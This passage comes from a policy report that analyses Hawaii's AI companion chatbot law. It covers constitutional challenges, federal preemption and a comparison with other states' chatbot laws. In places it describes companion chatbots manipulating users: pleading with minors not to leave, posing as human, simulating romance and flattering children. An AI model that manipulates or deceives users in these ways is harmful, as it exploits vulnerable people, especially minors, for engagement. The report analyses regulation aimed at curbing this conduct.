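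Hawaii may have trouble collecting penalties from the best-known companion company, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI and is in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but it makes penalties harder to collect. On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the company's business or assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Conditions on a sale could help users more than a large fine that goes unpaid.

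The attorneys general also raised privacy concerns because the company has collected sensitive information through users' chats. Hawaii's Act would give the state little help in protecting that information in a sale, because in March legislators removed the bill's limits on collecting and using personal data.

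## Whether the Act can withstand constitutional and federal challenge

In February 2026, the Hawaii Attorney General's office warned legislators in written testimony that parts of SB3001 might be unconstitutional. It said the bill risked a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourteenth, which requires laws to be clear enough to follow. All of the clauses it discussed were about what a chatbot may say or show to minors.

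| Clause in the January bill | The office's view | What it proposed | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of sentience, simulated emotional dependence, and romantic or sexual innuendo | Restricts speech by its content; the last two are also vague | Delete all three | Deleted |
| Statements that sexually objectify a minor | Possibly vague, because the bill had no definition | Define the term as sexual comments about the user's body or appearance | Definition adopted |
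| Sexually explicit images, and direct statements urging sexual conduct | Less vulnerable | No change | Kept |

The office accepted that the state has a "compelling governmental interest" in stopping chatbots from misleading people into thinking they are talking to a human. It proposed a narrower rule to serve that interest for users in a crisis, and the Act contains that rule almost word for word. The rule also restricts what a chatbot may say, but it covers only false impressions during a crisis, so it is much easier to defend than a ban on innuendo.

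The February advice did not cover two rules that the conference committee added later, one against encouraging serious violence and one against discouraging minors from leaving. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Report* (2026) describes both as clarifications without explaining why they were needed.

### How courts test laws about speech

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of the speech's subject or message. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to these laws, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Few laws meet this standard. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because the law only has to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

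In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that children have no right to see material that is obscene for them and that the checks burdened adults only incidentally. The ruling helps states keep sexual material from minors, but it does not give them the same freedom to restrict other speech to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's research showed only a correlation between the games and aggression.

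Courts are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the information must be factual and uncontroversial. The requirement must also be reasonably related to a goal such as preventing deception, and it must not be unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice described other providers' services and the subject was controversial. California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license, which was true and fairly uncontroversial. The Court ruled against that notice even under the lenient test because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was too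 burdensome.

Vagueness is a separate problem. A law is too vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more clarity from laws that restrict speech.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Most of these tests matter only if a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether it does. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, which Imua Alliance described in testimony filed with Hayashi's. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

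Judge Anne Conway let the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and the case settled in January 2026 before she decided.

There are good arguments for and against treating a chatbot's replies as speech protected by the First Amendment. Nobody at a company chooses the words of a particular reply, and a language model has no opinions of its own to express. But people do choose the training, the character's description and the rules about what it may say, and a user can value a conversation even if no person wrote the replies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that leaving such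 decisions to AI might weaken First Amendment protection.

Later cases may settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes a dispute over Colorado's AI law as a conflict between developers' free speech rights and rules on algorithmic discrimination. The suits by eight states that Bernard and Hendrix describe could also produce a ruling if OpenAI raises a First Amendment defense.

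Hawaii would be unwise to rely on the argument that an AI companion's replies are not speech. Even if a court agreed, a notice that the state orders a company to display might still count as compelled speech by the company.

### How Hawaii lost its election deepfake law

The Attorney General's office lost a First Amendment case over another AI law eleven days before it testified on SB3001. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled on Act 191 of 2024. In election years, that law banned people from recklessly distributing realistic fake depictions of someone's words or conduct if doing so risked harming a candidate or changing votes, unless the image or video carried a disclaimer.

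The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued along with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Governor Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but found that the state had less restrictive options, including fact-checking, public education and its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's expert accepted that education would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban.

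Park also found the law too broad, because it could apply to a private message that only one person saw, and too vague, because it made speakers guess whether officials would think their posts risked changing votes. She permanently barred the state from enforcing it. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satirical commentary.

The case shows that companies can challenge the chatbot law before Hawaii enforces it. The state had not prosecuted the Babylon Bee or O'Brien, but Park held that the state's failure to rule out enforcement created a credible threat. An operator whose companion chatbot tells teenagers "Please don't go" could also sue before enforcement, though it might be reluctant to include that message in a court filing.

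Hawaii would also face questions about its evidence. Park noted that the legislative history of Act 191 did not show whether legislators had considered less restrictive options. SB3001's committee reports do not show this either, and the bill's findings name no studies. These gaps would not necessarily defeat the Act, because Park relied on the state's expert witnesses when she found a compelling interest, and Hawaii could call researchers to testify about companion chatbots.

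A company would probably argue that the chatbot rules are unnecessary because section 480-2 already bans deception. The state has a better answer to this than it had in the deepfake case, because proving ordinary deception can take years, as the Plavix case showed. That is too long for a teenager to wait for a court to decide whether a chatbot should have disclosed that it was a machine.

Other differences also favor Hawaii. SB3001 regulates companies' products and carries only civil penalties, whereas Act 191 restricted political speech, which gets the strongest protection, and carried criminal penalties. Park's decision also does not bind other judges, even in the same court.

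If a court struck down one of the chatbot rules, the others could survive because the signed text has a severability clause, which preserves any provision that can work without the invalid one. Each rule therefore needs a separate assessment.

### The disclosure duties

The general notice is probably the rule in the Act least vulnerable to legal challenge. It applies only where people would probably be misled, so it corrects a likely deception. It is also factual and hard to call controversial, since nobody seriously disputes that an AI companion is not a person.

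A challenger would first try to avoid the lenient *Zauderer* test. Park's decision quotes a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Hawaii, that even a transparency requirement faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A company could argue that a conversation with a fictional boyfriend is closer to a novel than to an advertisement, and that a notice spoils the fiction as a label spoils a joke. But the notice describes the product and doesn't change the story. The lenient test also isn't limited to advertisements. The Ninth Circuit applied it in 2019 when it let Berkeley keep requiring phone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency exposure.

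The notice for minors is more open to challenge, because operators must give it even to a seventeen-year-old who knows she is talking to an AI. A company could argue, as in *NIFLA*, that the state is solving a hypothetical problem. Hawaii could reply that some children are confused and that a company cannot easily tell which ones. The burden is also small, since the Act sets no type size or exact wording.

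Recent cases about social media warnings will probably come up in any challenge to the Act. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). He found the requirement would likely fail strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). Colorado has appealed.

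NetChoice (2026), which brought that case, makes a similar argument against Minnesota's warning labels. It is also suing over labels in New York (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*) and California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). The California case matters most to Hawaii because any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers both states.

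These laws make companies repeat a state's view of disputed health research. Hawaii's notice states a plain fact about the product, so it could survive even if California's labels were struck down. The break reminder is closer to those warnings because "take a break" is advice, not a fact. But operators can use a persistent disclaimer instead, so none of them has to give that advice. That option weakens the reminder as a safety measure but makes it easier to defend in court.

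Nobody appears to have sued yet over Hawaii's Act or a similar chatbot law in another state. A suit would not automatically suspend the Act. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law on age checks and parental consent for social media while a challenge continued, according to the same Bloomberg Government article.

### The crisis and violence duties

A court might apply strict scrutiny to the crisis referral requirement. A hotline number is factual and uncontroversial, but the hotline is usually someone else's service, and in *NIFLA* that was one reason the Court refused to apply the lenient test. Hawaii would still have a good chance of winning, because preventing suicide is among the most compelling state interests. The duty also requires only reasonable efforts, applies only when a user raises the subject, and lets the operator choose the words. Few companies would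 want to lead a challenge to it, particularly those that already give referrals.

The duty to measure suicidal ideation regulates an operator's conduct rather than its companion's speech. Its weakness is the vague term "evidence-based". An operator that used a recognized clinical scale would struggle to argue that it couldn't tell whether it had complied. That argument would be more reasonable from an operator that relied on its own staff's judgment, especially if the state sought daily penalties.

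The ban on posing as professional care is likely to survive a constitutional challenge where it stops a company from misleading customers about what it sells. The rule against passing as human in a crisis is slightly more vulnerable. Park's decision cites the Supreme Court's refusal to treat all false statements as unprotected, so Hawaii could not win just by showing that the companion had lied. But the rule covers only people seeking or receiving help, and it is hard to think of a less restrictive way to keep suicidal users from believing they are talking to a person.

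The violence rule has a more serious problem. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state generally cannot punish someone for advocating violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Hawaii's rule requires neither intent nor imminence. A company could argue that the rule might cover a fantasy game in which a companion urges the user to stab a rival king. The state could answer that the rule covers only encouragement to injure a real person, and a court would probably accept that reading to avoid striking the rule down.

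The annual report could also draw a challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Hawaii also asks companies to describe policies about content, but a protocol for responding to self-harm is much less politically contentious. Because the count of referrals is only a number, it should be even safer from challenge.

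### Messages that discourage leaving

The rule against discouraging minors from leaving a conversation is probably the most vulnerable part of the Act. It bans replies because of their message, so an AI companion may say "See you tomorrow" but not "Please stay, I'm lonely." If a companion's output is speech, the rule looks content-based, and Hawaii would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

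The state would do better to present the rule as a limit on a manipulative business practice, similar to a ban on making subscriptions hard to cancel. It could argue that a companion's plea is part of the product's design and that the operator benefits when the user stays. That argument might not succeed. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can cause harm, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

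Hawaii's rule is much narrower than Arkansas's and has better evidence behind it than the law in *Brown* did. De Freitas and colleagues' randomized experiments on farewell messages could help the state show causation. But the experiments measured short delays before adults left the chat, and a judge could reasonably ask whether such delays prove harm to a fifteen-year-old.

The gaps in the rule's wording also make it harder to defend, because legislators could easily write a less restrictive version. They could improve the rule's chances of surviving a challenge by restoring HD3's exception for safety messages and naming the tactics it bans, such as guilt and threats.

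The rule on random rewards should be easier to defend, because rewards such as coins convey little and the rule applies only when an operator uses them to increase engagement. The duty to offer screen-time tools is also less restrictive than a Virginia law that a federal court blocked in February 2026. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports that the Virginia law would have imposed daily limits on minors' use of social media. Hawaii's Act leaves that choice to families.

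### Sexual content

The Attorney General's office relied on *Paxton* when it judged the rules on explicit images and on urging sexual conduct to be less vulnerable. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Texas's law covered material that is obscene for minors, which excludes anything with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. Hawaii borrowed its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal law on child sexual exploitation, which has no such exclusion. A company could therefore argue that the ban on images might cover a sex education diagram or a famous painting.

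That argument would more likely narrow the rule than invalidate it. Most of the images the rule covers have no such value, and operators need only take reasonable measures. The rule also applies only to known minors, so it does not restrict adults' access or require the age checks that were the main burden in *Paxton*.

*Paxton* offers less support for the ban on sexually objectifying statements, because a crude remark about a girl's body is offensive but not usually obscene. Adopting the Attorney General's definition made the ban less vague, but some vagueness remains. If a fourteen-year-old asks whether her breasts are developing normally, a factual answer might count as a sexual comment. A court could read "objectify" to exclude health information, but a cautious operator might block the answer anyway.

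### The executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single, lighter federal standard. The order directs the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It does not cancel any state law by itself, because a president cannot do that without authority from Congress.

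The order exempts "child safety protections" and some other areas from preemption (federal law overriding state law), according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. The exemption limits what the administration will ask Congress to override, but it does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. It also may not cover the parts of Hawaii's Act that protect adults, such as the general notice and the crisis referral.

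The administration has since shown little interest in challenging chatbot rules for children. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, it asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But it also asked Congress to leave in place state rules that protect children from harmful chatbot interactions, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

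In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This appeared to be the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. The equal protection argument does not obviously apply to a requirement to disclose that a chatbot is not human.

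The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of other "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, but Jenner & Block found that it still had not done so that spring. Hawaii's Act became law later, in July.

If the task force did challenge Hawaii's Act, it might argue that the Act interferes with interstate commerce. The Act's definition of a user is not limited to people in Hawaii, so a company could object that the state is regulating chats in other states. A court could avoid the problem by applying the Act only to users in Hawaii, which is almost certainly what legislators meant.

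### Bills in Congress

Congress has more power than the president to override Hawaii's rules, but its main chatbot bills would treat state laws differently.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, sponsored by Republican senator Josh Hawley, on April 30, 2026. The bill would use age verification to restrict chatbots for people under eighteen. It would also require companies to disclose that users are not talking to a human or a licensed professional, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. States could still apply their own laws if those laws were "at least as protective" of users, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

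Hawaii's Act might fail that test in places. It does not require age verification, and its general notice applies only when a user might be misled. But it does include a crisis protocol and a rule against discouraging minors from leaving. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty, and Hawaii's would do better if compared duty by duty.

Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reported that the GUARD Act was awaiting a full Senate vote, with no date set. Senator Marsha Blackburn has included the bill's chatbot rules in a broader AI proposal. The proposal's online safety rules for children would let states go further than the federal standard, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

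The CHATBOT Act is a bigger threat to Hawaii's protections for teenagers, although Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, introduced it in April 2026 with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), raises some of the same concerns as Hawaii's findings, including rewards and nudges that keep children talking.

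The federal bill would preempt conflicting state laws but let states pass their own protections for children under thirteen, The Daily Signal reports. Hawaii's Act protects everyone under eighteen, so its rules for users aged thirteen to seventeen would be at risk, depending largely on what counts as a conflict. On a narrow reading, both laws could apply, because an operator could offer family accounts and also stop its AI companion from begging teenagers to stay. A company would argue for a broader reading, in which Congress had settled how much protection teenagers should get.

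Two other Senate bills address some of the same issues. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children. In July 2026 Schatz also proposed a bill on AI disclosure. A federal disclosure rule would not automatically override Hawaii's notice requirements. Unless Congress chose to override state law, a company challenging those requirements would generally have to show that it could not obey both rules or that Hawaii's interfered with the federal one. That would be difficult if both simply required the company to tell people that they were talking to AI.

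## How Hawaii's rules compare with other states' laws

When the bill passed in May, Hawai'i House Democrats announced "some of the nation's first" consumer protections for conversational AI, and Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi State Legislature passes Artificial Intelligence Disclosure And Safety Act* repeated the phrase. The claim is accurate if it refers to when the Act took effect. New York's AI companion law had applied since November 5, 2025, and California's since January 1, 2026. Hawaii came third because its Act took effect on signing, while most states that had passed laws earlier gave companies until 2027 to comply.

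Hawaii enacted its law months after Washington and Oregon, which passed theirs in March. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June, before Governor Green signed Hawaii's. Most of the duties in Hawaii's law weren't new. New York already required crisis referrals, and California required break reminders for minors. The rule on violence also had precedents. ABA Journal reports that Texas prohibits using AI to encourage violence, and that New Hampshire's child endangerment laws cover chatbots that do so.

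### The count of states

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states on September 1, 2026: the three with laws in force, plus Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also gives a total of twelve, but for 2026 alone. Its list must differ, since New York and California passed their first laws in 2025.

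Sources also disagree about when Connecticut's law takes effect. Tobey and colleagues give 2027, while Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives October 1, 2026, which would make Connecticut the fourth state with a law in force.

The main changes since September have come from California and New York, which were already on the list and each enacted a second, stricter law for minors. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber could add to the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

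### Five laws compared

The table compares Hawaii's Act with laws in California (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), Washington (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026) and Oregon (Oregon Legislative Assembly, *Senate Bill 1546*, 2026), and with New York's first law (definitions in New York State Senate, *Section 1700*, 2025). It leaves out the second laws in California and New York.

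| | Hawaii | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Three-part relationship test, no exclusions | Same test, with exclusions | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exclusions | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship, with exclusions | Nearly the same test as Hawaii's, with exclusions |
| Disclosure to all users | If a reasonable person would think it human | At the start, at most once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start | If a reasonable person would think it human |
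| Reminder interval | Minors: one hour, or a permanent disclaimer instead | Everyone: three hours | Minors: three hours | Everyone: three hours; minors: one hour | Minors: three hours |
| Crisis duties | Refer users; measure risk | Detect risk; refer users | Refer users; prevent suicide content; measure suicidal ideation | Detect risk; refer users; prevent self-harm content | Detect risk; refer users to 988; prevent encouragement; follow up |
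| Limits for minors | Sexual content, random rewards, discouraging leaving | None | Sexual content | Sexual content and manipulation, including simulated romance | Sexual content, simulated romance, rewards, guilt about leaving |
| Reporting | Yearly to the health department, from 2028 | None | Yearly to the state, which publishes the data, from July 2027 | Company publishes its protocol and referral count | Company publishes a yearly report |
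| Private suits | No | No | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, under the consumer protection act | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Start date | July 14, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

California and Washington define chatbots by what they can do, while Hawaii, New York and Oregon cover only chatbots with specific features, including asking uninvited emotional questions. A developer that removed those questions might avoid the laws in Hawaii, New York and Oregon, but not those in California and Washington. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California and Washington's broader approach may also cover tutors and general assistants.

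### Where Hawaii is stricter

Hawaii has the strictest reminder requirement in the table. Its hourly reminder must disclose that the chatbot is artificial and suggest a break, while Washington's hourly notice only has to make the disclosure. California and Oregon require the break message every three hours.

But only Hawaii lets a company replace the reminders with a disclaimer that stays on the screen. The fifteen-year-old who chats from 7:00 until just past 10:00 p.m. might therefore get no reminder in Hawaii. She would get one in New York, California or Oregon, and three in Washington.

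Hawaii is the only one of the five states that currently requires measures against encouraging violence toward other people. California's second law will add such a requirement when it starts, but only for conversations with children, while Hawaii's applies to users of any age.

Hawaii's rule against discouraging users from leaving is also stricter as written, because Oregon and Washington require only reasonable measures. Oregon's rule is clearer, though. It covers simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a user wants to end a conversation, cut back or delete an account. That wording probably doesn't cover "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the message that kept adults longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. It is also less likely than Hawaii's to apply to a companion that asks a suicidal teenager to stay while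 she calls 988.

### Where Hawaii is weaker

The most important gap for children in Hawaii's law is that it has no express rule on companions simulating romance. Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques with minors, including "mimicking romantic partnership." Oregon restricts statements that simulate romantic interest, but lists them as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person think the companion was human. A company could therefore argue that Oregon's rule doesn't cover a romantic companion that is obviously artificial.

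Hawaii limits only unpredictable rewards, while Oregon limits rewards given "on a variable schedule or otherwise" if their purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize time in the app.

California, Washington and Oregon address what a companion may say about suicide and when it must refer someone for help. Washington requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, and a protocol that also covers eating disorders. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide how to help a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A company can arguably comply with Hawaii's Act by giving the user a crisis line's phone number and doing nothing more. New York's first law is similar to Hawaii's, requiring reasonable efforts to detect and address the risk, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

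Hawaii's law requires "evidence-based methods," a phrase also found in California's law, although Tobey and colleagues call Hawaii's requirement the only reference to clinical practice outside Oregon's law. Compared with California, Hawaii adds only the risk of self-harm to what companies must measure.

Oregon also makes it harder for companies to avoid knowing a user's age, because their duties to minors begin when a company "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Tobin and Jaisimha wanted a similar standard in Hawaii. Hawaii's "reasonable certainty" standard is probably stricter than California's, which requires that the operator "knows", but less strict than Oregon's. Washington applies its rules for minors to any chatbot directed at them, whether or not the company knows a particular user's age.

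### Who can sue

An injured user can sue under the California, Washington and Oregon laws but not under Hawaii's. California and Oregon allow the user to recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a family may have a claim worth bringing even if it cannot put a dollar figure on the harm. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) argues that this changes the economics of compliance from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay".

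Hawaii's penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, ten times those statutory damages, but only a state office can sue for them, so a child injured by a violation might receive nothing under the Act. Oregon relies on private lawsuits instead. Its attorney general cannot enforce the statute, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, so a missed reminder that harms nobody might go unpunished there.

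New York, like Hawaii, relies on public enforcement. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations of the first law, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1703*.

### The second laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119, on September 10. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

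The law deletes SB 243's duties to minors and adds a much longer set from July 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). By default, a minor may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory between conversations must also be off by default, though the memory rule is more flexible for users aged sixteen and seventeen. Only a parent can change the defaults. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Companies must also undergo independent audits, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

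Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The text is more flexible when a threat is credible and imminent. A company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

New York's second law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers nearly any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it includes general assistants, which Hawaii's Act probably doesn't cover. It bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, and using flattery. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

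Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said that several of these categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a homework helper that tells a twelve-year-old, "That's a great question, and I like your second paragraph best," has arguably flattered the child and expressed an opinion. New York's law gives children more protection than Hawaii's but is harder to follow.

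Once both laws are in force, Hawaii will be the only one of the five states whose companion law has no rule against a chatbot acting as a child's boyfriend or girlfriend.

### One app in five states

Suppose a company sells a companion app to adults and teenagers in all five states in August 2027. To use one set of rules nationwide, it has to find the strictest requirement for each part of the app.

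| Part of the app | Strictest rule | What Hawaii alone requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notices for adults | Washington: at the start and every three hours | A notice only if the companion could pass for human |
| Reminders for minors | Washington's hourly interval with Oregon's break message | The same reminder, or a permanent disclaimer |
| Time limits for minors | California: one hour per session and two hours a day by default | Tools that families may use |
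| Memory for minors | New York: no use of personal matters from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | No limit |
| Relationships with minors | New York: no suggestion of a personal relationship | No messages that discourage leaving |
| Suicide and self-harm | Oregon's follow-up with Washington's content limits | A referral and measurement of risk |
| Violence toward others | Hawaii for adults, California for minors | Reasonable measures for all users |

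A company using one design for all these states would take most of its design for minors from New York's law and its time limits from California's. Hawaii's law would add a separate rule only for conversations with adults about violence, although its rule on leaving would still matter where it is stricter than the others. The company could not rely on the disclaimer alone, because a reminder that satisfies both Washington's and Oregon's laws is the same as the one in Hawaii's second option. Gluck expects some companies may show hourly notices to all users because that is simpler than applying different intervals.

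A single version for all ages would be much harder to sell, because New York's rules for minors would remove nearly everything that attracts adults to a romantic companion. The company would therefore need an adult version too. Before letting someone in New York use that version, it would have to verify that the person was an adult, and the user's word would not be enough. It would have to offer at least two ways of checking, one of which either does not require a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

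If the company used those checks nationwide, adults in Hawaii would have to prove their age, even though the state's legislators tried to avoid making companies collect identity documents. The checks would also make Hawaii's rules more effective, because a company that had determined a user was fifteen would struggle to deny that it was reasonably certain of the user's age.

A company might follow the expensive rules only in the states that require them. New York's second law, for example, does not apply to users physically outside the state. Extra notices and better crisis responses cost little, so a company would probably provide those everywhere. But memory, romance and long sessions help keep users, so the company has a reason to keep allowing them for teenagers in Hawaii.

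These laws differ on what a companion may do after a crisis, though no two of them clearly order a company to do opposite things. If a fourteen-year-old tells her companion on Monday that she wants to die, a clinician might want the companion to ask her on Tuesday how she is. California allows a companion to keep information needed for a child's safety. New York's second law appears to prohibit the question, because asking it would use information about her mental health from an earlier session. A company that wanted its companion to check on users in this way would probably have to turn that feature off in New York.

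Reporting cannot be completely uniform either. Hawaii and California require filings with different agencies, Oregon requires a public report, and Washington requires the information on the company's website and in its app. The company could use the same underlying referral count for all four, provided it counted only the users each state intended it to count.

### The complaint about a patchwork

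Google warned in February of an unworkable patchwork of state laws, a complaint that has since become common. The Future of Privacy Forum, which counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) also reports concern about differences among the laws.

The states' laws mostly require the same things. Tobey and colleagues found four common principles in the twelve laws: disclosure, protection for minors, crisis safeguards and limits on posing as a professional. Eichen and Leong call the laws "broadly similar", and MultiState sees a "growing consensus".

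Both sides are partly right. A company can usually comply with several reminder or referral rules by following the strictest one, so those differences are a weak argument against state regulation. Differences in coverage are a bigger problem. Hawaii's Act may not cover the maker of a general assistant, while California's and Washington's laws possibly do and New York's second law almost certainly does. The argument that the rules overlap also weakened in the fall, when California added audits and New York added its twelve prohibitions.

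How hard strict rules are to meet also depends on a company's size. OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with access to useful tools, according to Lecher. That support makes it harder to argue that strict rules are unworkable for the largest companies. It is weaker evidence that a three-person firm could comply, because the firm would have to pay for legal advice and an independent audit out of much smaller revenues.

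### Whether the earlier laws changed anything

There is little evidence that the New York and California laws changed how companies behave. OpenAI now points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These resemble California's requirements, but OpenAI also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so it may have been responding to the lawsuits, the new laws or both.

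Liao and colleagues found a low crisis referral rate for Character.AI and Replika in a study published in 2026, after New York had begun requiring referrals. This is discouraging, but the simulated users were from Singapore, so an app that gave referrals only where the law required them could have given few in the study and still complied in New York.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on general consumer protection laws, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026), so the suits do not show that companion laws lead to enforcement. New York, California and Hawaii were not among the eight. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska sued, but their companion laws had not yet taken effect.

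Researchers could gather better evidence when Washington's and Oregon's laws start on January 1. They could run the same scripted conversations from accounts in those states before and after that date, and compare the changes with those in states that have no AI companion law.
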